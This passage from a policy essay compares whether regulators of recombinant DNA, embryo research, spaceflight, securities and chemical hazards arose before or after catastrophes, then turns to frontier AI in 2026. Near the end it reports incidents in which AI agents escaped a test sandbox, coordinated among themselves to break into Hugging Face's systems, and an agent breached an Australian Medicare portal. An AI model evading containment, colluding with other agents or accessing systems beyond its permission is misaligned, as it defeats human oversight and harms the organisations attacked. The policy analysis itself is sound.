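NIH set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974, less than three months after Berg's committee asked for one, and in June 1976 it issued guidelines that turned the Asilomar principles into detailed requirements. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed suite with airlocks, and three levels of biological containment. Experiments with primate DNA needed stricter precautions than those with frog DNA, on the theory that viruses hidden in primate cells were more likely to infect people. The guidelines banned some work, including cloning the genes for the most potent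 toxins and deliberately releasing altered organisms.

These rules applied to institutions that took NIH money, and other federal agencies soon adopted them for their own grants, but private companies could ignore them. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the system as self-regulation under the committee's guidance, based on scientists' sense of duty and NIH's ability to withhold funds. NIH took away some of Martin Cline's funding after the University of California, Los Angeles, researcher gave genetically altered cells to two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approvals.

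A funder that can withdraw a grant isn't a regulator as defined earlier, because it has no legal authority over anyone who doesn't want its money. The American controls on genetic engineering therefore had a founding date, 1974, but no power date. Cambridge, Massachusetts, came closer to regulating than the federal government did. In the summer of 1976 its council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard while a panel of residents studied them, and in February 1977 it passed an ordinance that bound every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded it.

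### The bills of 1977

For a few months a federal law looked likely. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing statutes could not cover all recombinant DNA work and recommended a new law. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission to write and enforce the rules, while Representative Paul Rogers, who chaired the House health subcommittee, wanted the health department to do it. Legislators also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones such as Cambridge's.

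Biologists who had called for caution in 1974 now lobbied against the bills because they thought these would write their early guesses about risk into a law that was hard to change. They also had new evidence from a June 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in infectious disease largely agreed that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become an epidemic germ by accident. Soon afterwards the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen reported that bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own inside living cells, which suggested that such combinations had been occurring in nature all along. Kennedy gave up on his bill that autumn, and Congress never passed such a law.

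Bills to regulate recombinant DNA research stalled in Congress in the late 1970s. The drug bill introduced in 1933 had also spent years in Congress, but 105 people died from taking Elixir Sulfanilamide before it passed. Nobody died from recombinant DNA, and the experts whose warning had started the process were now saying that they had overestimated the danger. The NIH guidelines for the research contained a procedure for amending them. NIH began loosening them in 1978 and had exempted most routine experiments by the early 1980s.

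Britain went further than the United States. Its general workplace safety act of 1974 already let inspectors prohibit dangerous work, and regulations that took effect in August 1978 required anyone doing genetic manipulation to notify the authorities first. Companies that funded their own research were not exempt. Britain may have found this easier because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, so officials already worried about laboratory escapes.

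### Embryos: moral concern and a licence

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in Oldham, in the north of England, on 25 July 1978. She was healthy, but Lord Glenarthur, the health minister who opened the main debate in the House of Lords six years later, recalled "understandable concern and some disquiet" about where the technology might lead, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. Doctors using IVF often created more embryos than they could implant, so scientists would have spare ones to experiment on.

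The government set up an inquiry in July 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. By June 1984 a Conservative MP, Elizabeth Peacock, was asking ministers to require licences for all embryo research and IVF. The health minister, Kenneth Clarke, agreed that the questions needed urgent consideration but wanted to see Warnock's findings first (Hansard, 1984). The Department of Health & Social Security published them that July as the *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984).

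The Warnock committee could not agree on the moral status of an embryo, and three of its sixteen members opposed all embryo research. The majority accepted research up to the fourteenth day after fertilisation, just before the appearance of the primitive streak, a groove that marks where the body will form. Warnock thought the exact day mattered less than having a number that nobody could argue about. The committee also proposed a ten-year limit on storing embryos and a ban on buying or selling them without a licence, both quoted by an MP in Hansard's *Human Fertilisation Warnock Report*. It wanted a new licensing body with legal powers to enforce these rules.

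Parliament took six years to create a regulator for embryo research, and nearly banned the research first. In February 1985 Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister, won a vote of 238 to 66 for a bill that would have outlawed any use of an embryo except to help a particular woman have a child. The bill failed because its opponents used up the available time, but the vote frightened scientists. Later that year the Medical Research Council, which funded much of the work, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority. It inspected clinics, reviewed research projects and published the results. About half its members came from outside medicine and science. It had no legal power to close a clinic that defied it.

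The voluntary body gave ministers a working model and showed that most clinics could accept licensing. Researchers also campaigned in public, and in April 1990, days before the decisive vote in the Commons, doctors in London announced that they had used embryo testing to help couples avoid passing on serious inherited diseases. MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began issuing licences in August 1991.

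The Act made it a crime to create, store or use an embryo outside the body without a licence. The HFEA could inspect premises and refuse or revoke a licence. It could not license anyone to keep an embryo past the fourteen-day limit, an offence that carried up to ten years in prison. Neither its chair nor its deputy chair could be a doctor or an embryo researcher.

This strong preventive power came 13 years after the first IVF birth, without a catastrophe or a near miss. Moral concern could support a law because the disputed act was certain to happen. People who feared recombinant DNA had to argue about whether an accident would happen, and new evidence weakened their case. Everyone agreed that scientists would experiment on embryos if Parliament let them, and no laboratory result could show that this was acceptable, so the concern lasted long enough to produce a statute.

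The United States had the same argument over embryo research but settled on a different compromise, without creating a regulator. Since 1996, Congress has refused to fund research that destroys embryos but has left private laboratories free to do it. Britain differed partly because its scientists wanted a law. They feared another bill like Powell's, and a licence offered them legal protection as well as limits.

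The HFEA has survived several proposals to abolish it or merge it with other bodies, according to Cave (2023) in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*. A parliamentary committee reviewed the Act in the mid-2000s, and one of its members wrote in the Progress Educational Trust's *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws* that the Act's ethical foundations were still sound but that the Act and the HFEA were struggling to keep up with technology and changing social attitudes. Parliament amended the Act in 2008.

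### Rockets: protecting everyone but the passengers

Before 1984 no single American agency dealt with private rockets. When the company Space Services launched one from Texas in 1982, it had to seek clearances from one federal office after another. Companies wanted one place to apply. The government also had a reason to oversee launches, because under the space treaties of 1967 and 1972 a country is responsible for its private firms' launches and may have to pay for the damage. In October 1984 Congress put the Department of Transportation in charge of licensing launches, and the department set up an office to do it. The office moved into the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1995.

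According to the congressional auditor GAO, a company needs a licence for each launch or series of launches, and must show that it won't endanger people and property not involved in the flight. The regulator that protects these bystanders was founded and given its licensing power in 1984, before any catastrophe in the commercial launch industry.

Passenger safety became an issue twenty years later, in 2004, when Burt Rutan's SpaceShipOne made the first privately funded crewed spaceflights and companies began planning to sell seats. It was unclear whether the FAA could regulate the safety of the people on board. Congress answered that question in the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act, which became law on 23 December 2004.

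The Act let the FAA regulate the design and operation of passenger spacecraft. Under the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements*, however, each rule in the first eight years could only restrict a design feature or practice that had led to a death or serious injury on a commercial human spaceflight, or had contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of one. The FAA must also describe the incident when it issues the rule. In the meantime, passengers fly by informed consent. The company must tell them in writing about the risks and its safety record, and state that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers must then sign their consent.

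In the House debate on the *Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004* on 19 November (Congressional Record, 2004), Science Committee chair Sherwood Boehlert of New York argued that the industry was still for "visionaries and daredevils and adventurers" who chose the risk. He said the FAA would only be guessing if it judged untested rockets, and that it made no sense to treat a vehicle that had flown three times like a Boeing 747. The bill's sponsor, Dana Rohrabacher of California, warned that rejecting it would "strangle this baby in its crib" and leave passengers with no rules at all.

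James Oberstar of Minnesota, the senior Democrat on the Transportation Committee, asked whether the ticket would carry a disclaimer that the government would provide no safety until the passenger was dead. A former colleague had accused the FAA of a "tombstone mentality", acting only after someone died, and Oberstar thought the bill would make that the law. Rohrabacher replied that the FAA could also act after a dangerous event in which nobody was hurt. The bill did allow this, but the FAA would still have to wait for such an event before acting.

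The bill passed. At an aviation hearing in February 2005, according to The Space Review, Boehlert said the law struck the right balance, while Oberstar attacked it again. Oberstar (2005), in *Introducing a Bill to Enhance the Safety of Commercial Space Flight*, proposed that the FAA put minimum safety standards for crew and passengers in every licence, while allowing for the inherent risks of spaceflight. The bill did not become law. He pointed out that federal regulation of aircraft since the 1920s had not prevented the development of the jet. This is a good answer to the claim that any early rule stops a technology from advancing, but it does not show that the FAA would have written good rules for rockets in 2005.

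### A deadline that keeps moving

The bar was due to end in December 2012. Congress has changed that date eight times, in four cases by six months or less. The bar is now due to end on 1 January 2028, 23 years after the Act became law. FAA's *Human Space Flight* gives the same date.

The industry had its first death in flight on 31 October 2014. SpaceShipTwo, which Rutan's old company was testing for Virgin Galactic, broke up over the Mojave Desert because the co-pilot unlocked its movable tail too early. He died, and the pilot was badly hurt. The accident met the legal test for a new rule, but the FAA did not issue one. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, did not recommend one either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). The board did find that the FAA had let the company fly without a proper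 analysis of pilot error, which the permit rules already required.

By May 2025 companies had flown 51 commercial human missions under FAA licences or permits, and only one, a SpaceShipTwo flight, had been fatal. Thirty-six of the missions, including that one, were suborbital, so their fatal accident rate is 2.8 percent, though a rate based on one accident isn't very reliable.

The FAA told Congress in 2023 that the industry was ready for the bar on regulation to end. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, agreed in an independent assessment that Congress had ordered. RAND did not find that the bar had helped companies develop voluntary safety standards, one of its purposes. The companies' advisory committee at the FAA disagreed, saying regulation should wait until flights were routine, "which could take decades". A SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze designs before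 the industry had found safer ones, and that the FAA was already too stretched to write them. GAO confirmed that the FAA's space office had regularly been short of staff. The Alliance for Space Development asks for at least eight more years in *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*.

Even if Congress lets the bar expire, passengers will have to wait for protection. In 2023 the FAA estimated that a final rule would take about five years from the start of an expert committee that April, and it had hoped to begin drafting well before 2028. The government's priorities have also changed. Mondaq's *U.S. Space Dominance* (2026) reports that an August 2026 policy aims for more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030, and that in July the FAA proposed waiving several laws, most of them environmental, for launch licences.

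The FAA also has a duty to promote the commercial space industry it licenses, as the Atomic Energy Commission once did for nuclear power. It had the same duty for airlines until 1996, when Congress removed it after a high-profile crash. Congress kept the duty for space, and in 2004 only ordered a study of whether to separate promotion from licensing.

### What took the place of a disaster

| Field | Expert warning | Moral concern | Practitioners' wish for public confidence | Government control of money or sites |
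|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, United States | Strong, then withdrawn | Minor | Strong, but through self-regulation | Strong: NIH grants |
| Embryo research, Britain | Minor | Strong and lasting | Strong after the 1985 vote | Some: the Medical Research Council |
| Launch licences, 1984 | Minor | None | Some; companies mainly wanted one licence | Strong: federal launch ranges and treaty duties |
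| Passenger rules, 2004 | Disputed | None | Some; companies preferred informed consent | Weak |

Expert warning worked fastest. American biologists went from a letter of concern to a worldwide pause in about a year, and to detailed rules in three. But when the same experts learned more and reasonably withdrew their warning, political support for a law disappeared. A regulator that depends only on expert warning therefore needs a statute before the experts change their minds, or needs them to stay worried.

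Officials could act sooner where the government already controlled the money or the sites, because they did not need a new law. NIH attached conditions to grants it already gave, and the federal government already ran the main launch ranges and their safety rules. Government control of fuel and know-how had also saved time in nuclear power. Such control ends where private money takes over. NIH could not bind a biotechnology company, and the FAA has not yet written occupant safety rules for the private spacecraft that have replaced some of the government's own.

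The aviation industry's wish for public confidence led to a strong law in 1926, because airlines needed nervous passengers to trust them. Spaceflight companies in 2004 had much less to gain from a federal certificate, because their customers accepted danger or even liked it. British embryologists wanted public confidence because they feared that Parliament might ban their work, more than they feared losing patients, and a licence was the best protection on offer.

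In these cases, a regulator got real power when the people it would regulate stood to gain from it, through either a market or protection from something worse. This pattern is based on only a handful of cases, and embryology regulation also needed a moral campaign.

### Were these bodies weak, or the dangers unreal?

The American regulators created before any disaster mostly had limited powers. NIH could not regulate private companies, and the FAA is barred from regulating passenger safety on commercial spaceflights. They are therefore weak evidence that regulators don't need disasters. Britain's HFEA is stronger evidence because it is backed by criminal law.

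Governments also gave up little by regulating recombinant DNA early, because the feared harms were never likely. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 appeal to pause some experiments and soon regretted it as needless alarm. A supporter of early regulation can reply that the absence of harm doesn't show whether containment prevented it or it was never going to happen. The National Library of Medicine seems to accept both views. It credits the guidelines with avoiding potential problems but also reports that experience showed the dangers to be minimal, which would have left little to avoid.

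For recombinant DNA, there is some evidence on whether the early rules prevented a disaster or the danger was small anyway. NIH loosened the rules in stages, and biologists went on to do enormous numbers of gene-splicing experiments on ordinary laboratory benches, with no known outbreak. If strict containment had been preventing a common danger, relaxing it should have led to visible harm, so the early rules on routine work probably prevented little. The same test can't be applied to work with potent toxins or dangerous germs, because NIH kept tight controls on it, and those controls may have prevented disasters.

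The pause over this false alarm delayed the first major medical use by perhaps a year or two, if at all. Scientists at Genentech and the City of Hope research centre made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the FDA approved it in 1982. If Congress had passed Kennedy's bill, the early estimates of risk might have been harder to correct, which is the danger Romano sees in laws passed during a crisis.

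The fourteen-day limit on embryo research had almost no effect for its first quarter of a century, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 a team at Cambridge University kept some alive for 13 days and then ended the experiment because of the law.

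## How strong is the pattern once cases are counted?

Coal mines and steamboats fit the claim that regulators follow disasters, while aviation and British embryo research contradict it, so anyone can pick examples for either side. A fairer test starts from a list of cases compiled by a fixed rule, which should include disasters after which governments did nothing.

### Thirteen American agencies

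Kelly (2024), in *Paths to an AI Agency*, reviewed the origins of thirteen American agencies to see how the country might create one for AI. He wrote the paper in four weeks for a course on AI governance. He studied four agencies in detail: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Department of Homeland Security, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the Space Bureau of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites. He outlined the other nine in an appendix.

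Kelly found that agencies often form in response to a clear crisis, though in many cases a long social or political movement had prepared the way. Governments usually create an agency by combining existing offices. Large agencies tend to be harder to create than small ones, however much support they have, and can cause confusion if their scope is vague. Small agencies usually have a specific job.

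President Nixon assembled the EPA in 1970 from offices in several departments, after a decade of environmental campaigning and a large oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, in 1969. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 by merging 22 agencies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. CISA began in 2018, when Congress renamed and strengthened an office inside that department. The FCC opened the Space Bureau in 2023 by splitting an existing bureau, because companies were applying to launch far more satellites. The two large bodies followed a shock, while no single disaster led to the two small ones, so a crisis may matter most for creating large agencies.

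The EPA is a partial exception to Kelly's point about size. Nixon sent his plan to Congress in July 1970 and the agency opened that December, because the law then let a president reorganise offices unless Congress objected. Congress gave the EPA strong new powers over air pollution within weeks of its opening, but its founding, like the other three, was a reorganisation. CISA still mostly advises companies rather than regulating them. Kelly's summary does not separate an agency's founding from its powers, and all thirteen of his cases are agencies that were created.

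### Two centuries of corporate scandals

The largest statistical test is an accounting study, *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018), which examines whether scandals come before new rules or after them. The researchers searched newspapers, legal texts and histories for 26 countries from 1800 to 2015, starting later where the records did, and found 2,244 scandals and 1,081 new regulations. A scandal had to cause public uproar and be serious enough to hurt investors. They included fraud, embezzlement and insider trading but left out general financial crises. The journal accepted their plan before they had results, which made it harder to keep trying methods until one gave a striking answer.

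For each country and year, they recorded whether at least one new scandal came to light and whether at least one new regulation passed. They tested whether scandals in the previous three years helped to predict a new regulation, after allowing for regulations in those same three years, income per person, inflation and lasting differences between countries. This method, which economists call a Granger test, can show that scandals tend to come before regulations, but not that they cause them.

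Scandals tended to come before new regulations. A country with a scandal in each of the previous three years was about 6 percentage points more likely to adopt a new regulation than a country with none. On average, countries adopted at least one new regulation in 21 percent of years. Momentum within government predicted new rules better than scandals did, since a run of recent regulations raised the chance of another by 13 points.

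The scandal effect is also fragile. It barely holds when the model allows for worldwide trends, and when Hail and colleagues looked only at accounting scandals and accounting rules, it appeared only in their simplest model. They found it in 14 of the 26 countries. It did not appear before 1946, when few countries were democracies and scandals may have put less pressure on politicians. It did not appear after 1970 either, when scandals became so common that the test had few scandal-free years for comparison. Japan, for example, had only eight.

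New regulations also made later scandals more likely, by 12 percentage points. Companies may have moved their misconduct to areas that the new rules did not cover, or the rules may have turned accepted conduct into an offence. American companies, for example, could treat bribes to foreign officials as a cost of doing business until Congress made them a crime in 1977. The data cannot separate these explanations. Several famous laws came before the scandals people associate with them. Parliament passed the Bubble Act in June 1720, a few months before the price of South Sea Company stock collapsed.

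This is the best available evidence that the common claim holds on average, but it concerns scandals and rules rather than catastrophes and regulators. A disaster that kills hundreds of people may have a much larger effect than a fraud. The average country had a scandal about every three and a half years, and no industry has catastrophes that often.

### Crashes and securities law

Stock market crashes are closer to catastrophes. In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, Banner looked at three hundred years of English and American history and found that new securities regulation came after crashes. Lawyers in the 1990s wondered whether computers would change how governments regulated the stock market. Banner thought they would not, because faster stagecoaches, the telegraph and the telephone had each changed trading without causing a burst of new rules.

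Banner found that every new regulation in eighteenth-century England, and even every proposed one, followed a sustained fall in prices. He lists six such falls between 1720 and the early 1770s, and Parliament considered new rules during or soon after all of them except the decline of 1758 to 1762. New York passed the first significant American securities law in 1792, just after that year's crash. Banner calls the pattern a general trend rather than an absolute rule.

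His explanation is that the public always distrusts speculators, but too many people oppose restrictions while rising prices are making them money. When prices fall, much of that opposition disappears. This resembles Wilson's account of why organised industries can block a law until a disaster, except that in a boom the opponents include many ordinary investors. His explanation also implies that a crash can lead to new rules even if nobody has learned anything new about the market.

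The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the most commonly cited example. Hail, Tahoun and Wang, in *Can Regulators Prevent Corporate Scandals?*, list the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 among the standard cases of regulation after a crisis. Share prices crashed in October 1929 and had lost almost nine-tenths of their value by the summer of 1932. The 1933 Act required companies to register new securities before selling them to the public, and let the Federal Trade Commission block a sale if the registration was misleading. A year later, Congress created the SEC and transferred these powers to it.

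The crash of 1929 clearly came before federal securities regulation, but Congress took more than three years to pass the first federal securities law, and did so only after voters had replaced President Herbert Hoover with Franklin Roosevelt. Some states had acted earlier. In 1911 Kansas began requiring most sellers of securities to get the state's permission first, and many other states copied it. Those laws came before the 1929 crash but after the panic of 1907 and many earlier panics, so finance would still not count as a case of regulation before catastrophe if it were dated from the state laws.

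### Fifteen cases with three dates

The table uses the definitions in the first chapter and covers the fields from the earlier chapters, plus the SEC. Nuclear power, drugs and genetic engineering appear more than once because the answer differs between countries. Vaccines and other drugs have separate rows, as do the bystanders and passengers of private spaceflight, because Congress treated them differently.

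| Field | Regulator founded | Preventive power | First catastrophe in that country | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, US | 1838 | 1852 | 1830 | After |
| Coal mines, US | 1910 | 1952 | 1907 at the latest | After |
| Securities, US | 1934 | 1933 | 1929 at the latest | After |
| Drugs, Britain | 1963 | 1968 | By 1961 | After |
| Drugs other than vaccines, US | 1906 | 1938 | 1930 | Body before, power after |
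| Vaccines, US | 1902 | 1902 | None by 1902 | Before |
| Aviation, US | 1926 | 1926 | 1947 | Before |
| Nuclear power, US | 1946 | 1954 | 1979 | Before |
| Nuclear power, Japan | 1950s | 1950s | 2011 | Before |
| Genetic engineering, Britain | 1976 | 1978 | None | Before |
| Rocket launches (bystanders), US | 1984 | 1984 | None | Before |
| Embryo research, Britain | 1990 | 1991 | None | Before |
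| Genetic engineering, US | 1974 | None | None | Body only |
| Private spaceflight (passengers), US | 1984 | None; barred until 2028 | None | Body only |
| Nuclear power, Britain | 1959 | 1959 | 1957, if the higher death estimates are right | Unclear |

In seven of the fifteen cases, a regulator had preventive power before the first catastrophe. In four, both the regulator and its power came after. American drug regulation is the only case in which the body existed before the catastrophe but gained preventive power after it. In two more, a body exists without preventive power and no catastrophe has happened yet. The remaining case, the British nuclear inspectorate, is unclear.

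The claim that regulators arise only after catastrophes is therefore false, and it doesn't hold for most of the regulators in this list. But a regulator that arose before a catastrophe may still have arisen after people died. Vaccine licences followed the tetanus deaths of 1901, the aviation law followed many small crashes, and Britain's rules on genetic engineering followed its fatal smallpox escape. Of the seven "before" cases, only rocket launches, embryo research and, if the atomic bombings don't count, American nuclear power were regulated without such deaths happening first.

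Counting each American industry once and leaving out the foreign cases gives eight industries. Steamboats, coal mines and securities got their regulators after a catastrophe, while aviation, nuclear power and rocket launches got theirs before. The drug agency existed before it had the power to regulate, and the body overseeing genetic engineering never got that power. The split is therefore three to three, with two mixed cases, and adding one or two industries could make it uneven.

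### The disasters that created no regulator

Everything in the table has a regulator or something like one, because the table started from agencies. Most researchers have chosen their cases the same way. IAPS's *AI-Relevant Regulatory Precedents* searched systematically for precedents for advanced AI by scoring all US federal agencies on five variables. This is better than picking whichever agencies come to mind, but it can only find industries that someone decided to regulate.

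Other researchers start from crises that led to new laws. Michael (2006), in *Self-Regulation for Safety and Security*, derived a general pattern from the attacks of 2001, the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, the meatpacking scandal of 1906 and the bank failures of 1933. He argues that the government first creates a large new federal presence, which calms people even before it achieves anything, and soon has to show results, usually with the industry's help. This may describe well what happens once a government acts, but it cannot show how often a crisis leads to action, because the government acted in all four cases.

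Testing whether disasters produce regulators requires four kinds of case:

| | Government created a regulator or gave one preventive power | Government did neither |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe had happened** | Steamboats 1852, securities 1934, drugs 1938 | Jamaica ginger 1930, Texas City 1947 |
| **No catastrophe yet** | Aviation 1926, nuclear power 1954, embryo research 1990 | The American genetic-engineering bills of 1977, and a great many hazards that nobody has listed |

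People who say that regulators follow disasters usually compare the two cells on the left. Testing whether a disaster makes a regulator more likely requires comparing the top row with the bottom row.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 hazardous industries have had a catastrophe and 10 of those 20 then got a regulator, while 8 of the other 80 got one without a catastrophe. Of the 18 regulators, 8 (44 percent) arose before a catastrophe, which is close to the seven in fifteen above. Yet half of the industries with a catastrophe got a regulator, compared with one in ten of the others. So even if many regulators came first, disasters could still make regulation five times as likely.

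Hail and colleagues avoided this problem by also counting years with a scandal but no new regulation, and years with neither. No one seems to have done the same for catastrophes across industries. The bottom-right cell is the hardest to fill, because a hazard that never killed many people and never got a regulator leaves few records.

### Texas City

On 16 April 1947 a cargo ship loaded with ammonium nitrate fertiliser caught fire and exploded at the docks in Texas City, Texas. A second ship carrying the same chemical exploded early the next morning. ABA Journal's *April 16, 1947* gives the toll as 568 dead and 3,500 injured. The National Research Council counts more than 600 deaths and over $100 million in property damage, roughly $1.5 billion in today's money. The port of Houston had banned loading ammonium nitrate, but Coast Guard rules allowed it at Texas City. *The Texas City Disaster,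 1947* describes the explosions as still the country's worst industrial catastrophe by number of casualties.

Despite the scale of this disaster, Congress did not create a regulator for chemical storage or chemical plants, so scale alone is not enough to produce one. The Coast Guard, which already regulated dangerous cargo, worked on new rules and asked the National Research Council for advice. According to the history of the disaster, people soon put aside the question of blame, apart from the damage suits. About 8,500 claimants sued the federal government. The Supreme Court rejected their claims in 1953, and Congress voted them compensation in 1955.

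The Texas City disaster was visible and had thousands of organised victims, but it lacked an agreed culprit and, apparently, a pending bill that covered industry on land. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a fifth as many people and led to a law within a year. This supports the view that deaths alone do little to bring about regulation, but does not prove it, because the disasters also differed in other ways. For example, voters feared poisoned medicine at home, while most Americans did not live near a fertiliser dock.

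Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, in 1970. OSHA's rules covered ammonium nitrate fertiliser but allowed companies to store it in wooden bins, and did not require sprinklers unless a site held more than 2,500 tons. On 17 April 2013, about 30 tons exploded at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, killing 15 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported after investigating that OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985 and that American standards for the chemical had apparently not changed for decades. British guidance had told companies since 1996 to store ammonium nitrate in buildings that would not burn.

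OSHA considered adding ammonium nitrate and similar chemicals to its main accident-prevention rule in the late 1990s but dropped the idea in 2001. In 2002, after counting 167 earlier accidents, the Chemical Safety Board urged OSHA and the EPA to cover such chemicals. Neither had done so by the time of the West explosion in 2013. Three years later, according to The Synergist (2016), the board still found that neither agency regulated fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate adequately. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that 83 percent of the 40 Texas sites that stored it were within a quarter of a mile of a home. After an ammonium nitrate explosion wrecked much of Beirut in 2020, Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee asked OSHA to resume work on the rule, citing both explosions.

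Whether Texas City belongs in the "did neither" cell depends on how long after a disaster a law can still count as a response. OSHA came 23 years later, and if a delay that long is allowed, almost any law could count as a response to almost any disaster. A fixed limit, such as five years, would avoid this problem, but the 1852 steamboat law would then count as a response to later steamboat catastrophes but not to the first.

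### Bhopal

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Union Carbide made the same chemical at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. That plant had a near miss in August 1985, when a leak of other chemicals sent more than a hundred people to hospital.

Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which required companies to tell local officials what dangerous chemicals they held. The act gave nobody the power to stop a company from holding them. The West fertiliser company complied, and in 2012 it reported up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate to the county's emergency planning committee. The Chemical Safety Board found no sign that anyone used the report to plan for an explosion, and the town's volunteer firefighters did not know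 the danger when they went to fight the fire.

In 1990 Congress went further and ordered OSHA and the EPA to write rules to prevent chemical accidents, which they issued in 1992 and 1996. It also set up the Chemical Safety Board, which opened in 1998. The board can investigate accidents and make recommendations but, as The Texas Tribune notes, cannot enforce anything, so it is not a regulator. Counting only the new agencies that followed Bhopal would include the board but miss the more important change, the preventive rules issued by two existing regulators.

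Bhopal is hard to place in either cell of the top row. The United States responded first with disclosure requirements, within two years. Preventive rules took eight to twelve years and came after other accidents, including a 1989 explosion that killed 23 people at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas. Those rules did not cover the chemical that exploded at Texas City.

### How easily the count changes

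The fifteen-case table counts disasters from the regulator's own country and leaves out acts of war. Counting the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as nuclear catastrophes would move American, Japanese and British nuclear power to "after". The "before" cases would fall from seven to five and the "after" cases would rise from four to seven.

If foreign military accidents also counted, only three or four "before" cases would remain. The American launch office of 1984 would become an "after" case, because a Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad in 1960 and killed dozens of people, possibly more than a hundred. But the Soviet Union kept that accident secret until 1989, so Congress cannot have been responding to it. Aviation would be borderline, because the French navy lost an airship with about 50 people aboard in 1923.

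The narrower rule gives the more sensible answer for rockets, but the bombings are harder to dismiss because they influenced Congress in 1946. If any demonstration of a technology's power counts as a warning disaster, only a few regulators came first. If only accidents in the regulated industry count, the table has seven "before" cases and four "after".

Even without these disputes, fifteen cases show very little. If they were a random sample of all regulators, the true share that came before a catastrophe could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 70 percent. But they are mostly well-known cases, and people choose precedents for AI partly because the technology was new and frightening, as nuclear power and gene splicing were. Such technologies may attract regulators earlier than dull ones like fertiliser storage.

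The cases also influenced one another. Britain regulated genetic engineering after American biologists had raised the alarm, and Japan licensed reactors while the United States was promoting them abroad. In finance, Hail and colleagues found that new British rules made new rules in other countries more likely. The table therefore contains fewer than fifteen independent decisions, and the range of plausible shares is wider than calculated.

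## Have the AI incidents of 2026 produced a regulator?

The fifteen-case table leaves out frontier AI because most of the laws that would give anyone power over it haven't been passed. Frontier AI also hasn't had a catastrophe. But two incidents in 2026 frightened politicians, and by early December there were nearly five months of official responses to examine.

In July, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped a test in which they were prompted to find and exploit software weaknesses, and broke into Hugging Face's computers. METR (August 2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

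The second incident became public in September, when Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the Senate on 2 December. The agent had got into a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Sanders called this the first known case of a rogue AI system breaching a sovereign government, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

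Neither incident is known to have killed or injured anyone, and nobody has put the damage anywhere near $1 billion, so neither was a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack was a near miss under California's SB 53. The law's definition lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the attack arguably involved both, but it did too little harm to qualify. The Australian case is harder to classify, because getting into a government portal does not by itself show that the agent could have done great damage there.

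Sanders also listed outages in air travel, banking and email, and a several-day failure of a classified communications system at the National Security Agency. He quoted the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, as saying that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A banking outage could easily cost more than $1 billion, and if an AI system had caused one, frontier AI would already have had its first catastrophe. But listing the outages in a speech does not establish that AI caused them, and people were attacking banks with ordinary software long before 2026.

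### The bodies that already exist

In November 2023, Britain founded its AI Safety Institute and the United States announced a similar one inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that sets technical standards. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or attack a computer network.

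Companies let them do this voluntarily, and neither body can delay a release because of what it finds. Both are in much the same position as the Bureau of Mines in 1910, which had no right to enter a mine. AI companies have been more willing than mine owners were to give the government access, often before a model goes on sale, but they can withdraw that access.

The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act of 2024 has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It enforces them through the AI Office, which it set up in 2024. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks, secure them against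 theft and report serious incidents.

The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers before anyone is hurt.

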